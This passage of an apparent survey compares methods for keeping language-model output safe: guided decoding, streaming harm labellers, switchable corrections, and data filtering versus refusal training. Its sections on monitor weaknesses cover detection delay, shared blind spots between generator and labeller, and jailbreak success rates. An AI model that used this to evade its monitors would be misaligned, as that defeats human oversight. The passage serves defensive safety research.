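The formula also compares tokens only with each other, as Safe Beam Search does. If every plausible next word has a 0.1 chance of being clean, the factors cancel out and leave the generator's output unchanged.

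### Where the clean probability comes from

The formula requires the labeller's estimate for every candidate token. If the vocabulary has 20,000 tokens, an ordinary classifier would have to run 20,000 times for each token written. Four systems show how researchers avoided this.

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) adjusts the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers from which the generator predicts the next token, instead of scoring the candidates. It trains a small classifier on those states. At each step, the program works out which small change to the states would raise the classifier's score, makes the change, and repeats this up to ten times before picking a token. The generator's weights stay the same, but the method needs access to the generator's internals and is very slow. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM, compared with 0.06 for the same generator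 alone.

FUDGE keeps the formula but scores fewer candidate tokens. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) tested it in *DIRECTOR* with a 300-million-parameter classifier that scored only the ten most probable tokens at each step. It still took 2.0 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the generator alone. When the researchers gave the chatbot toxic messages, a separate classifier judged 62.8% of its replies safe with FUDGE, barely more than the 60.7% without it.

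FUDGE did much better at keeping a chatbot from contradicting itself, raising the share of consistent replies from 77% to 88%. It may have done badly on toxicity because the ten most probable tokens often all continued a hostile reply. The comparison also comes from a rival system's designers.

GeDi turns a labelled generator into a labeller. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on toxic and non-toxic comments, each with its label in front, and ran it twice at every step, once under each label. A token that is much more probable under "toxic" is a sign of toxicity. If both labels are equally likely beforehand and only the latest token counts, then

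p(clean | token) = p(token | clean) / [p(token | clean) + p(token | toxic)]

If the small model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.01 under "clean" and 0.09 under "toxic", the word's clean probability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1. GeDi's full formula uses the probability of the whole text so far under each label and adjusts for its length. Two runs of the small model, one under each label, give the clean probability of every token in the vocabulary. Krause and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 10,000 times less computation than running a classifier on each candidate.

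"GeDi: Generative Discriminator Guided Sequence Generation" used a model with 345 million parameters to guide GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. The guide increased generation time from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token. Human raters scored 100 samples from each system for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average fell from 1.45 without the guide to 1.17 with it. Ratings for language quality rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4.

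An experiment in "GeDi: Generative Discriminator Guided Sequence Generation" supports using a labelled model to guide a separate generator rather than to write the text itself. The researchers trained a small model on film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked for cheerful continuations of book chapters. Raters thought 61% of the results resembled film reviews when the small model wrote them under the "positive" label, compared with 2% when it only guided GPT-2 XL. The guidance compares the small model's word probabilities under the two labels. Both labels make film vocabulary more probable, so the comparison cancels that effect and leaves mainly the difference in tone.

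Zhang and Wan (2023) observed in *MIL-Decoding* that a toxic comment is usually toxic because of a few words, while the available labels apply to whole comments. They therefore used multiple instance learning, in which a network scores every token and predicts the whole comment's label from those scores alone. To predict well, the network must give high scores to the tokens that make comments toxic. They trained it on about two million non-toxic and 250,000 toxic comments.

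During generation, the network scores each of the most probable next tokens in context. The program discards scores below a threshold, subtracts a multiple of each remaining score from the generator's probability for that token, and rescales the probabilities. Zhang and Wan compared this with other methods on GPT-2 Medium, using continuations of up to 20 tokens. Human raters scored 300 continuations per method.

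| Method | Toxicity (0–2) | Fluency (1–5) | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.52 | 3.76 | 0.012 |
| PPLM | 0.30 | 3.64 | 5.777 |
| GeDi | 0.35 | 3.02 | 0.413 |
| MIL-Decoding | 0.09 | 3.25 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic comments | 0.19 | 3.79 | 0.013 |

MIL-Decoding produced the least toxic text and was the fastest of the three outside methods, with some loss of fluency. Training the generator further on clean comments (last row) beat PPLM and GeDi on both toxicity and fluency and added almost no time, which counts against outside steering.

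The timings depend heavily on the software. GeDi was 34 times slower than the generator alone in Zhang and Wan's test, but only 1.6 times slower in its designers' own test. Zhang and Wan's generator was about as small as the guide, which would account for roughly a threefold slowdown. Two of their automatic toxicity scores also conflict. GPT-2 reportedly produced a continuation scoring at least 0.5 for only 35% of prompts, yet its highest score per prompt averaged 0.81. With the other 65% of prompts below 0.5, that average could not exceed 0.68, so the human ratings are safer to rely on.

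Steering one token at a time can also come too late. In one of Zhang and Wan's examples, the generator had already written "going out if you're not going to do like a" and was about to finish with an insult. MIL-Decoding blocked the insult and produced "rejecter" instead, which makes no sense. A better sentence would have needed different wording several words earlier, but the network evaluates only the next token.

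### Labellers that read the reply as it streams

Many services now show a reply to the user while the generator is still writing it. If the labeller checks only finished replies, the user either sees unwanted content before it is caught or has to wait for the whole reply. A streaming labeller reads the request and the reply so far, updates its estimate of whether the content is unwanted after every token, and signals when the service should stop. It doesn't need the generator's probabilities or internals. It can cut the reply short, but it doesn't affect which words the generator chooses before that point.

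HaloGuard 2.0 is an open model of this kind with 0.8 billion parameters. For every harmful reply in its training data, Lenin and colleagues recorded the onset, the point where the harm begins. Tokens count as safe before the onset and unsafe from there to the end. A reply that opens with "I can't help with that, but here is how it is generally done" becomes unsafe only where the instructions start. Training gives extra weight to the 16 tokens on either side of the onset, because the labeller learns from them when to react.

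The finished labeller signals a stop if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. For example, the scores 0.10, 0.75, 0.40, 0.72 and 0.81 would trigger a stop at the fifth token. The first condition catches very short harmful answers, and the second catches a gradual drift into harmful content without reacting to a single moderately high score.

The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 learned to judge the request instead of the reply. This shortcut worked in training because nearly 98% of the harmful replies in the data were harmful from the first token. Lenin and colleagues tested for it with 332 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same request, with one reply safe throughout and the other turning harmful partway. The labeller flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. In the harmful replies, its first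 flag typically came 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

The researchers then wrote about 106,000 new replies, mostly in matched pairs, with half of the harmful ones starting out safe. They trained a copy of the labeller on these replies and averaged its weights with the original's. The average F1 on six English test collections rose from 72.8% to 83.6%. The released version missed 19.5% of harmful replies, down from 30.2%, and wrongly flagged 14.3% of safe ones, down from 23.0%.

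These figures are probably too favourable. Lenin and colleagues chose the two thresholds on the test collections. To check how much this mattered, they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other, which lowered F1 only to 83.3%. But they had also used the labeller's errors on those collections to decide what new training replies to write, and splitting the data afterwards doesn't correct for that.

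A false alarm rate of 14.3% would be far too high for ordinary conversation. If 1% of replies were harmful, the service would stop about 18 safe replies for every harmful one. The rate should be lower in practice, because the test collections concentrate on sensitive subjects.

Averaging the weights also made the labeller worse at detecting harm that begins partway through a reply. In an earlier round of the experiment, the averaged model detected 47.6% of these onsets, while the copy trained on the new replies detected 72.6% but had a lower overall F1. Lenin and colleagues suggest that services concerned about early detection may prefer a model closer to the copy.

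The labeller can stop the output only after some harmful tokens have appeared. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) measured this delay for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a similar labeller with 0.6 billion parameters. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe replies, it caught 84.7% of harmful ones, typically 7 tokens after the harm began. Allowing only 1% false alarms reduced the share caught to 61.0% and lengthened the typical delay to 17 tokens. Even seven tokens, which might only start a sentence, could contain a complete password. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of output when no leak is acceptable.

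The definition of harm limits these labellers as well. HaloGuard 2.0 treats a rude reply as safe if it doesn't help with anything harmful, so it would let a reply like "you idiot" through.

### Switching on a correction

Stopping a reply partway leaves the user with an incomplete answer. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is instead meant to steer the reply in a safe direction. It was built for models that answer questions about images and text. The generator's original weights stay frozen, and the roughly six million added weights that make the correction are switched off most of the time.

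A recogniser decides when to switch the correction on. It is a single layer that reads the generator's final hidden state, so it depends on the generator and isn't a separate network. At each step, the system works as follows:

1. The generator computes its hidden state and the probabilities for the next token.
2. The recogniser estimates from the hidden state whether the reply is about to become unsafe.
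3. The generator picks the token from the probabilities it has already computed.
4. If the recogniser's estimate was above 0.8, the correction applies to the next eight tokens.

A warning at token 20 triggers a correction that covers tokens 21 to 28, and another at token 25 extends it to token 33. The correction starts at least one token after the warning, so Ma and colleagues trained the recogniser to react just before the harm begins.

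The correction was trained on harmful replies cut off at that point, and learned to add a short transition, such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. The table shows the results for a nine-billion-parameter generator, averaged over five safety tests and three tests of general ability.

| Version | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged generator | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 |
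| Correction always on | 89.41 | 60.44 |

Leaving the correction on all the time was slightly safer but reduced general ability much more. With SafeRI, the share of harmful replies to one collection of harmful requests fell from 4.5% to 0.75%. Average safety improved less on the three other generators, by 0.7 to 1.2 points.

The result depends on the settings. When the correction lasted 12 tokens instead of 8, the safety score dropped to 86.54, no better than the unchanged generator. Ma and colleagues chose the duration and threshold using the same tests they report results on, so the gain may be smaller on other tests. An automated attack that rewrites a request until the model complies succeeded within ten attempts about 24% to 25% of the time, with or without SafeRI.

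Between 4% and 8% of the recogniser's first activations were false alarms on harmless text. Those shares come from safety tests full of risky requests, so they don't show how often SafeRI would interfere with ordinary conversation. SafeRI also slowed the generator from 32.7 to 20.5 tokens per second on 20 harmful requests, and the replies took 19% longer although they were shorter. The recogniser, with about 8,000 weights, is too small to explain much of this delay, so most of it presumably comes from how the software switches the correction on and off.

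### One network with two outputs

If a recogniser can work from the generator's hidden states, a second network may be unnecessary. Director, a system by Arora and colleagues, trains one network both to generate text and to label it. A shared body processes the text and passes its result to two small output layers, or heads. One head gives the probability of each possible next token, and the other gives the probability that the text will be acceptable after that token. The guided decoding formula then combines the two probabilities.

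FUDGE runs its classifier separately on each candidate, while Director scores the whole vocabulary in one step. Arora and colleagues trained Director by alternating between ordinary text, which trains its language-modelling head, and labelled text, which trains its classifier head. Both kinds of text also update the body that the heads share.

Researchers compared the method with others on replies to toxic messages. The reranker generates several complete replies and uses a separate labeller to choose among them. The third column shows how closely replies in ordinary conversation match those written by people.

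| Method | Safe replies | Match with human replies (F1) | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 60.7% | 0.159 | 0.23 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 0.153 | 0.25 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 0.154 | 1.99 |
| Director, body frozen | 77.5% | 0.157 | 0.52 |
| Director | 90.3% | 0.156 | 0.32 |
| Director with neutral scores for unlabelled tokens | 93.3% | 0.158 | 0.29 |

A labelled text provides a label for only one of the thousands of possible next tokens at each position, so the last version adds a training term that pulls the scores of the other tokens towards a neutral 0.5.

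Director was the safest by a wide margin and took little extra time. Human judges confirmed the improvement, rating 107 of its 150 replies safe compared with 54 for the generator alone. The reranker reached only 74.6%, even though its labeller was the same classifier that judged the final replies. Presumably, none of the candidates was safe in many of the remaining cases.

The frozen version of Director comes closest to an unchanged generator, since it adds only the second head. It beat FUDGE and the reranker but fell well short of the full Director. Most of the advantage therefore came from training the body on the labels. This loses the main practical benefit of an outside labeller, because a new definition of "unwanted" means retraining the generator. Arora and colleagues also found that Director predicted ordinary text slightly worse than the original model.

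### A labeller that borrows the generator's weights

Zibakhsh and colleagues try to get the accuracy of a trained labeller without changing the generator. Their system, ToRA, is designed for assistants that run on a user's own machine. When a model serves one person, the machine spends most of each step fetching weights from memory, and much of its computing capacity is idle. ToRA fetches each shared weight once and uses it for two calculations, one for the generator and one for a verifier that labels the text.

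The generator and the verifier share the lower half of the network. In the upper half, the verifier adds 2.4 million weights of its own and ends in a small classifier. It also reads the generator's stored representations of earlier tokens instead of keeping its own. The generator takes no input from the verifier, so adding the verifier doesn't change the generator's output.

The researchers compared ToRA with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is a separate network, and with SingProbe, a small classifier that reads the generator's hidden states. The generator and Qwen3Guard-Stream each had 0.6 billion parameters. The third and fourth columns use a threshold that flags at most 5% of safe replies in a calibration set.

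| Labeller | F1 on replies | Harmful replies caught | Typical delay | Added time per token | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 80.4% | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 86% | 2,049 MiB |
| SingProbe | 77.6% | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 1.6% | 6.3 MiB |
| ToRA | 81.4% | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 3.5% | 9.3 MiB |

ToRA was about as accurate as the separate network and used almost as little compute as the probe. But on a different set of safe replies, it wrongly flagged 8.3%, close to the separate network's 8.6% and well above the probe's 4.8%. A threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% on one set of replies may not do so on another.

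ToRA's typical delay was shorter partly because it reacts to a single high score, while Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two, but the training labels mattered more. In a trial without onset labels, ToRA caught a similar share of harmful replies, but typically 25 tokens after the harm began. With labels only at the end of each reply, it caught 19.9%.

The extra weights also mattered. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained a probe on the unmodified hidden states with the same data and end-of-reply labels, and it reached an F1 of 72.5%, compared with ToRA's 81.5%. The frozen version of Director also fell short. A generator's hidden states evidently contain some information about safety, but a labeller does better when it can adapt the calculation that produces them.

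The speed comparison favours ToRA. A separate labeller as large as the generator adds a great deal of time, but the same labeller would add very little next to a generator a hundred times larger. A busy server also has less idle capacity for ToRA to use, while a separate labeller can process many replies together. HaloGuard 2.0 takes 22 milliseconds to check one token of a single reply, but averages 0.37 milliseconds per token when it checks 64 replies at once. It can also check one token while the generator writes the next, so the user notices a delay only if the labeller is slower than the generator.

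ToRA also has to be retrained for each new generator, because its verifier depends on that generator's weights. A company that offers many models, or rents one from another firm, would still have reason to prefer a separate network.

### Whether separate networks fail independently

Supporters of separate networks also argue that two networks trained apart are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Suppose an attack gets a harmful reply out of the generator in 10% of attempts, and the labeller misses 20% of harmful replies. If the failures are independent, only 2% of attempts succeed. But if the attacks that work on the generator also confuse the labeller, and it misses half of those replies, then 5% succeed.

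HaloGuard 2.0's miss rate varies too much between test collections for simple multiplication to be reliable. It missed 7.0% of harmful replies in one collection and 30.1% in another, which includes many replies to requests written to deceive a model. With the 10% attack from the example, 0.7% of attempts would get through at the first rate and 3.0% at the second.

The labeller and the generator will probably fail on some of the same requests. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 mostly judged the request, so a disguise that made a dangerous request look innocent to the generator could easily have fooled the labeller too. The two networks may also share blind spots if they come from the same model family. HaloGuard 2.0 is built on a small Qwen3.5 model, and a company could well use it to check a larger model from that family.

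Sharing a network probably increases the overlap. ToRA's verifier reads the generator's own representations of the conversation, so an input that distorts those representations can affect both. The verifier also learned where harm begins from Qwen3Guard-Stream, so running the two together might add less protection than their separate scores suggest. A separate labeller at least forms its own representation of the text, although HaloGuard 2.0 also reads the user's request and is therefore still exposed to whatever the attacker writes.

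None of these experiments directly measures how often the generator and the labeller fail on the same attempt. Zibakhsh and colleagues replayed stored replies, and Lenin and colleagues leave joint tests of their input and output labellers to future work. A direct test would attack the generator and the labeller together and compare their joint failure rate with the product of their separate failure rates.

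## Whether a generator must know the content it suppresses

When an outside labeller misses a dangerous request, the generator may still refuse it, or may know too little to give a useful answer. Developers would like both safeguards, but the two may conflict, because a generator might need to understand a dangerous request to refuse it while still answering harmless ones that resemble it.

Lee and colleagues argue that a generator should know the content it suppresses. In their view, a model that learns only to refuse also starts refusing harmless questions close to the dangerous subject, and a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it must withhold better. Rathi and Radford prefer a generator that never learned the subject, and found such a generator can still learn to refuse questions about it.

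A generator that has learned the suppressed content gives an accurate answer when it fails to refuse, while one that hasn't gives a wrong answer, such as that bullying causes botulism. A wrong answer could hinder someone trying to make a weapon, but it could also mislead someone who is ill, so a generator that lacks the knowledge still has to learn to refuse.

Much of the evidence for knowledge comes from experiments on toxic language rather than on refusal. These experiments measured how well a model recognises such language or how easily a developer can stop the model from writing it.

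### Recognising toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compares models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on different versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. An automatic scorer rated each document's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed the documents above a threshold. For one version, they removed the least toxic documents instead. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text in four test sets, and separately measured how much toxic text it wrote. The table shows the changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

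| Documents discarded | Share of C4 kept | Recognising toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering at 0.5 reduced toxic output by about a third and the ability to recognise it by less than 2%. The strictest filter reduced recognition more, but mostly on difficult examples. The score fell from 91.1 to 90.2 on Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements, and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a collection of deliberately tricky examples.

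The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the documents, but the loss in recognition probably didn't come from having less text. Recognition improved by 1.8% when the researchers instead filtered C4 for writing quality and kept only 46% of it. The size of the loss depends on the collection. On the Pile, which mixes web pages with books, research papers and code, the strictest toxicity filter reduced recognition by 2.7%.

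These models learned to write whatever toxic text they read. Wang and colleagues separated recognizing toxic text from writing it by letting OLMo 1B read toxic Reddit posts without rewarding it for predicting the toxic parts. They measured recognition with linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a generator's hidden state. Each probe was trained on 8,000 comments from the CivilComments collection, half of them toxic, and then classified another 2,000. The score was AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random toxic comment above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

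The original OLMo, which was trained on little toxic text, did worst. Both versions of SLUNG did better than the model trained in the ordinary way to generate the toxic posts. Training on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences didn't help, so the improvement came from the toxic text rather than familiarity with Reddit. Fine-tuning on instructions raised every model's score, and the SLUNG models still had the best balance between recognising toxicity and avoiding it.

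A generator can therefore learn to recognise insults without learning to write them, which weakens the case for training it on everything. It is less clear why SLUNG beat ordinary training on the same posts. Ordinary training may use the final hidden state mostly to predict the next word of an insult, while masking lets that state hold information that helps predict later, harmless words. The probes read only that final state, so the advantage might be smaller elsewhere in the network. A probe can also find information that the generator never uses in its replies, and Wang and colleagues did not test refusals.

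### Toxic training data and later control

Some researchers go further and add toxic text on purpose. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that it makes a model's toxicity easier to remove later. A network usually has to represent more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

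Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. Suppose the directions for toxicity and slang are 60° apart. Their overlap is 0.5, so pushing the hidden state one unit away from toxicity also moves it half a unit away from slang. At 80°, the side effect falls to 0.17.

Li and colleagues found that in toy networks with 12 features and only four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. The difference shrank as they added examples of the rare features. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity in a way that overlaps heavily with unrelated concepts.

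They then trained OLMo 1B models from scratch on a fixed amount of C4 plus 4chan posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the text. Probes of individual attention heads detected toxicity only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model with 25% 4chan posts than in the model with none. More heads also reached high accuracy, which was more useful for steering than the average gain.

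The table compares the clean model with one whose training data was 10% 4chan posts. Prompting means adding an instruction to be respectful, and steering pushes the output of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model writes. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary web text means more damage to general ability.

| Training text | Treatment | Toxicity (Toxigen) | Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | Loss on web text |
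|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Prompting | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompting | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

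Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but weak steering reversed the order. On Toxigen, the clean model was still more toxic with strong steering than the 4chan model was with weak steering, and it lost much more of its general ability. The 4chan model's advantage was less consistent on RealToxicityPrompts, where medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model led to similar toxicity and a similar loss of general ability.

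Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, gave a clearer result on that test. It left the clean model with a toxicity of 29.7 and the 4chan model with 13.0, at nearly the same loss. Ordinary fine-tuning left them at 28.0 and 25.8. Toxicity under steering was lowest with about 10% 4chan posts and rose when more were added.

The clean model still saw some toxic text in training, since about 0.6% of C4's documents are toxic according to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). The experiment therefore compares a little exposure with a lot, and a little may have been enough for the model to learn the basics of toxicity.

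Rathi and Radford cite studies by Longpre and colleagues and by Li and colleagues as evidence that removing unwanted text can make correct refusals harder to train. Neither study measured refusals. Li and colleagues came closest when they ran an automated attack with 200 harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests to the clean model and 38.5% of requests to the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model more, so that model may have produced fewer harmful answers partly because the quality of its answers fell.

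### Refusing some questions within a subject

Lee and colleagues did measure refusals in their tests of Token Inoculation, which ties the hazardous answers to a marker token. They define

refusal selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1, and one that refuses hazardous and harmless questions equally often scores 0. With virology as the harmless subject, the open-ended results give scores of 0.66 (1 − 30.1/87.9) for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for plain refusal training.

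To find out whether knowledge causes this selectivity, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers after the marker token during fine-tuning. They tested five levels from 30% to 100%, with five runs at each. Every run started from the same model and used the same refusals and ordinary training material. They then supplied the token and measured how many hazardous questions each model could still answer.

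Models that answered more of them correctly also tended to refuse more selectively. The rank correlation was 0.54 over 24 runs, where 1 means both measures rank the models identically and 0 means no relationship.

This is weaker evidence of causation than it sounds, because the correlation uses each model's final accuracy rather than the share of correct answers the researchers assigned. A run that simply trained well could have improved in both accuracy and refusals. In another version of the experiment, with answers several sentences long, the correlation was 0.68 with final accuracy and 0.52 with the assigned share. The second figure is the better test of causation, but it comes from only 15 runs and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). In the main version, the researchers also excluded one of the 25 runs because of its refusal rates, which is risky when refusals are the outcome.

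All the models had learned the same biology in pretraining, so the experiment didn't compare models that knew the biology with models that didn't, either. With only 30% of the answers correct, barely more than chance, the models were learning almost random letters. The results suggest that training a model on wrong answers makes its refusals less selective, but a model that had never learned the biology might behave differently.

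Lee and colleagues also looked for the boundary between questions the model refused and questions it answered. They reduced the model's hidden state just before each reply to two dimensions, one of which ran roughly from harmless to hazardous. The virology and hazardous questions overlapped heavily, with 43% of the virology questions inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. After plain refusal training, the model's refusal rate depended only on a question's position along the harmless-to-hazardous dimension. After Token Inoculation, the refusal rate for hazardous questions rose to 100% along that dimension, while the rate for virology questions at the same positions never rose much above a third.

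They suggest that the model bases its refusals on the answer it would otherwise give. This fits the plot, but the model with plain refusal training started with the same knowledge and still refused many harmless questions. Evidently, a model must also learn to use its knowledge of the subject when deciding whether to refuse.

### Refusing a subject the generator never learned

Rathi and Radford tested the opposite case by fine-tuning 1.8-billion-parameter generators, some of them pretrained without most medical text, to refuse health questions and answer general requests. They repeated the training three times for each generator, tested it on new questions, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals.

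The generator trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, but did not refuse general requests noticeably more often. The one trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The one trained with document filtering did worst, because it refused general requests almost as often as health questions. The pattern was similar when the generators learned to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence.

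Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing is easier after token removal because the generator only has to detect unfamiliar words. For example, "What does amoxicillin treat?" contains a word that was almost absent from its training input, while "What does a carburettor do?" does not. This explanation also fits the result for loss masking, where the generator still received the medical words as input and refused no more often than the unfiltered one. It fits document filtering less well, because that generator should have received fewer medical words than the unfiltered one, yet it was worse at separating the two kinds of question.

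A generator can't identify which part of medicine a question belongs to just by detecting unfamiliar words. Probes could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered generators as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the generators grew. But probes on the filtered generators did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering therefore doesn't allow fine control over several forgotten subjects. For example, a developer would struggle to make the generator refuse neurology questions but direct people with infections to a clinic.

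The filtered generator refused twice as many health questions as the unfiltered one, so the unfiltered one can't have refused much more than half. Knowledge alone doesn't cause such a low rate, since Lee and colleagues' much larger model kept its knowledge and refused about 95% of hazardous questions after plain refusal training. Rathi and Radford's test probably shows how easily a small generator learns a rule from limited training, not the best refusal rate it could reach.

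The general requests also had little to do with medicine. The researchers did not check whether the filtered generators refused questions about ordinary biology, the topic on which Lee and colleagues found most of the unnecessary refusals.

### Whether the results conflict

The experiments on toxicity and medicine mostly address different questions. Toxicity is a way of speaking that uses common words. A generator can learn "you" and "idiot" separately from harmless text, so no filter can make "you idiot" look unfamiliar without removing much of the language. Medicine has a large specialist vocabulary that a filter can remove. Rathi and Radford use this difference to reconcile their results with the earlier work on toxicity, and their argument is convincing but limited.

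Vocabulary helps less with hazardous biology, because a question about how a vaccine works and one about how a virus could evade it may contain nearly the same words. A generator that has never learned virology would probably refuse both or neither. Users would lose little if it refused the vaccine question, though, because it couldn't answer well anyway. Selective refusal matters only if the developer wants the generator to answer some questions about the subject.

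Rathi and Radford's results favour keeping the generator ignorant of a subject if the developer can give up that whole subject. A generator that must help virologists needs to know virology, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that training it on the hazardous answers makes its refusals more precise. It remains unknown whether a generator could learn only the useful part of a subject and still refuse the right questions.

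Even if the generator doesn't know the unwanted content, some network in the system needs to recognise it. Rathi and Radford's first labels came from Gemma 2 9B, which had learned a lot of medicine. A service could also keep a labeller running to recognise dangerous requests so that the generator wouldn't have to, but this would bring back the original problem of what happens when the labeller misses one.

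An experiment on the open question could start with a subject that has a harmless and a forbidden part with shared vocabulary. Ordinary doses and overdoses of the same medicines would be one example. Researchers would train four generators of the same size:

1. One learns from all the text.
2. One reads the forbidden part under loss masking.
3. One trains with the forbidden part removed.
4. One trains with the whole subject removed.

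All four would then receive the same refusal training, and a copy of the first would also be trained on the forbidden answers, placed after a marker token. Comparing the copy with the original would separate the effect of having the knowledge from the effect of practising the answers.

The test would need forbidden questions, harmless questions about the same medicines, and unrelated requests. Researchers should compare the generators' unnecessary refusals at the same refusal rate on forbidden questions, because a generator that refuses very little will also make few unnecessary refusals. They should also check how well each generator answers the harmless questions. If the third generator matched the first and its copy on both measures, developers could withhold the forbidden part without losing precision. If it refused many more of the harmless questions, the result would favour Lee and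 colleagues' view. The second generator would show whether reading the forbidden text is enough, as Wang and colleagues found for recognising toxicity. Repeating the test with insults and news reports that quote them would show whether the answer differs when the unwanted content is a way of speaking.

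## How accurate and how fine the labels must be

A generator usually relies mainly on the labels to determine what counts as unwanted, whether or not it has learned the unwanted content, so a wrong label affects it much as a right one would. If the labeller marks "you idiot" as clean, a rewriting system leaves the phrase in the sentence, conditional training puts it under the "good" marker, and loss masking lets the generator learn to write it.

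Random mistakes in training labels do less harm than mistakes that follow a pattern, because the generator learns from millions of labels and random errors partly cancel out. When the labeller instead runs alongside a finished generator, every mistake directly affects someone's output.

### Which mistakes cost more

Suppose a labeller gives a unit a probability p of being unwanted. Let M be the cost of missing an unwanted unit and F the cost of wrongly marking a clean one. Marking the unit costs (1 − p) · F on average, and leaving it unmarked costs p · M, so marking is the better choice when

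p > F / (F + M)

The threshold should be 0.1 if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false mark, and 0.9 if the reverse is true. The harm from each error depends on what the system does with the label.

| Use of the label | Effect of a miss | Effect of a false mark | Usually worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting planted instructions | The agent may obey an attacker | The agent loses a line of the document | Miss |
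| Rewriting offensive text | An insult stays in | A harmless sentence changes its meaning | Depends on the user |
| Conditional training | The generator learns an insult under the "good" marker | It learns harmless text under the "bad" marker | Miss |
| Loss masking or token removal | The generator learns unwanted content | It loses a harmless example | Miss |
| Training against labelled text | The generator learns unwanted content | It learns to avoid harmless text | False mark |
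| Steering the next token | An unwanted word stays probable | A harmless word becomes improbable | Depends on the strength |
| Stopping a reply | The user sees harmful text | The user loses a good answer | False mark, if harm is rare |

SLUNG, which lets a generator train on toxic posts without learning to imitate them, shows how far apart the best thresholds for masking and penalising can be. Wang and colleagues could mask every sentence with a toxicity score above 0.0001, more than half of the Reddit tokens, without measurably worsening the model's predictions of harmless Reddit text. They had to limit the unlikelihood loss to sentences scoring above 0.99, because penalising the doubtful ones slightly damaged the model. The scores probably aren't accurate probabilities, so the thresholds can't be used to calculate exactly how harmful each kind of labelling error is, but they differ in the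 direction the formula predicts.

### Labelling tokens or whole documents

Rathi and Radford compared token and document labels at thresholds that filtered between 3% and 50% of all training tokens. At each threshold, they trained a generator with 521 million parameters and measured its loss on medical and biology papers. For the same medical loss, token filtering consistently gave a lower biology loss than document filtering.

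Documents that mix medical and other text explain much of this. The document labeller classed 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the token labels, so discarding them removes as much other text as medical text. By the same token labels, 37% of all documents were more than 10% medical, so at least 19% of all documents passed the document filter despite being more than 10% medical.

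The document labeller nevertheless had the higher F1 score, at 94.1% compared with 89.4% for the token labeller. Deciding whether a whole document is medical is easier than deciding whether each token is, but the resulting label is less useful. F1 scores are therefore a poor guide to which labeller makes the better filter when their labels cover different amounts of text.

### Making token labels with a sparse autoencoder

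Rathi and Radford's token labels came from features that a sparse autoencoder found in the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B. The numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret one by one, because each contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the hidden state into a much longer list, in which almost every entry is zero, and then back again. In its simplest form,

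f = ReLU(W · h + b)  and  ĥ = V · f + d

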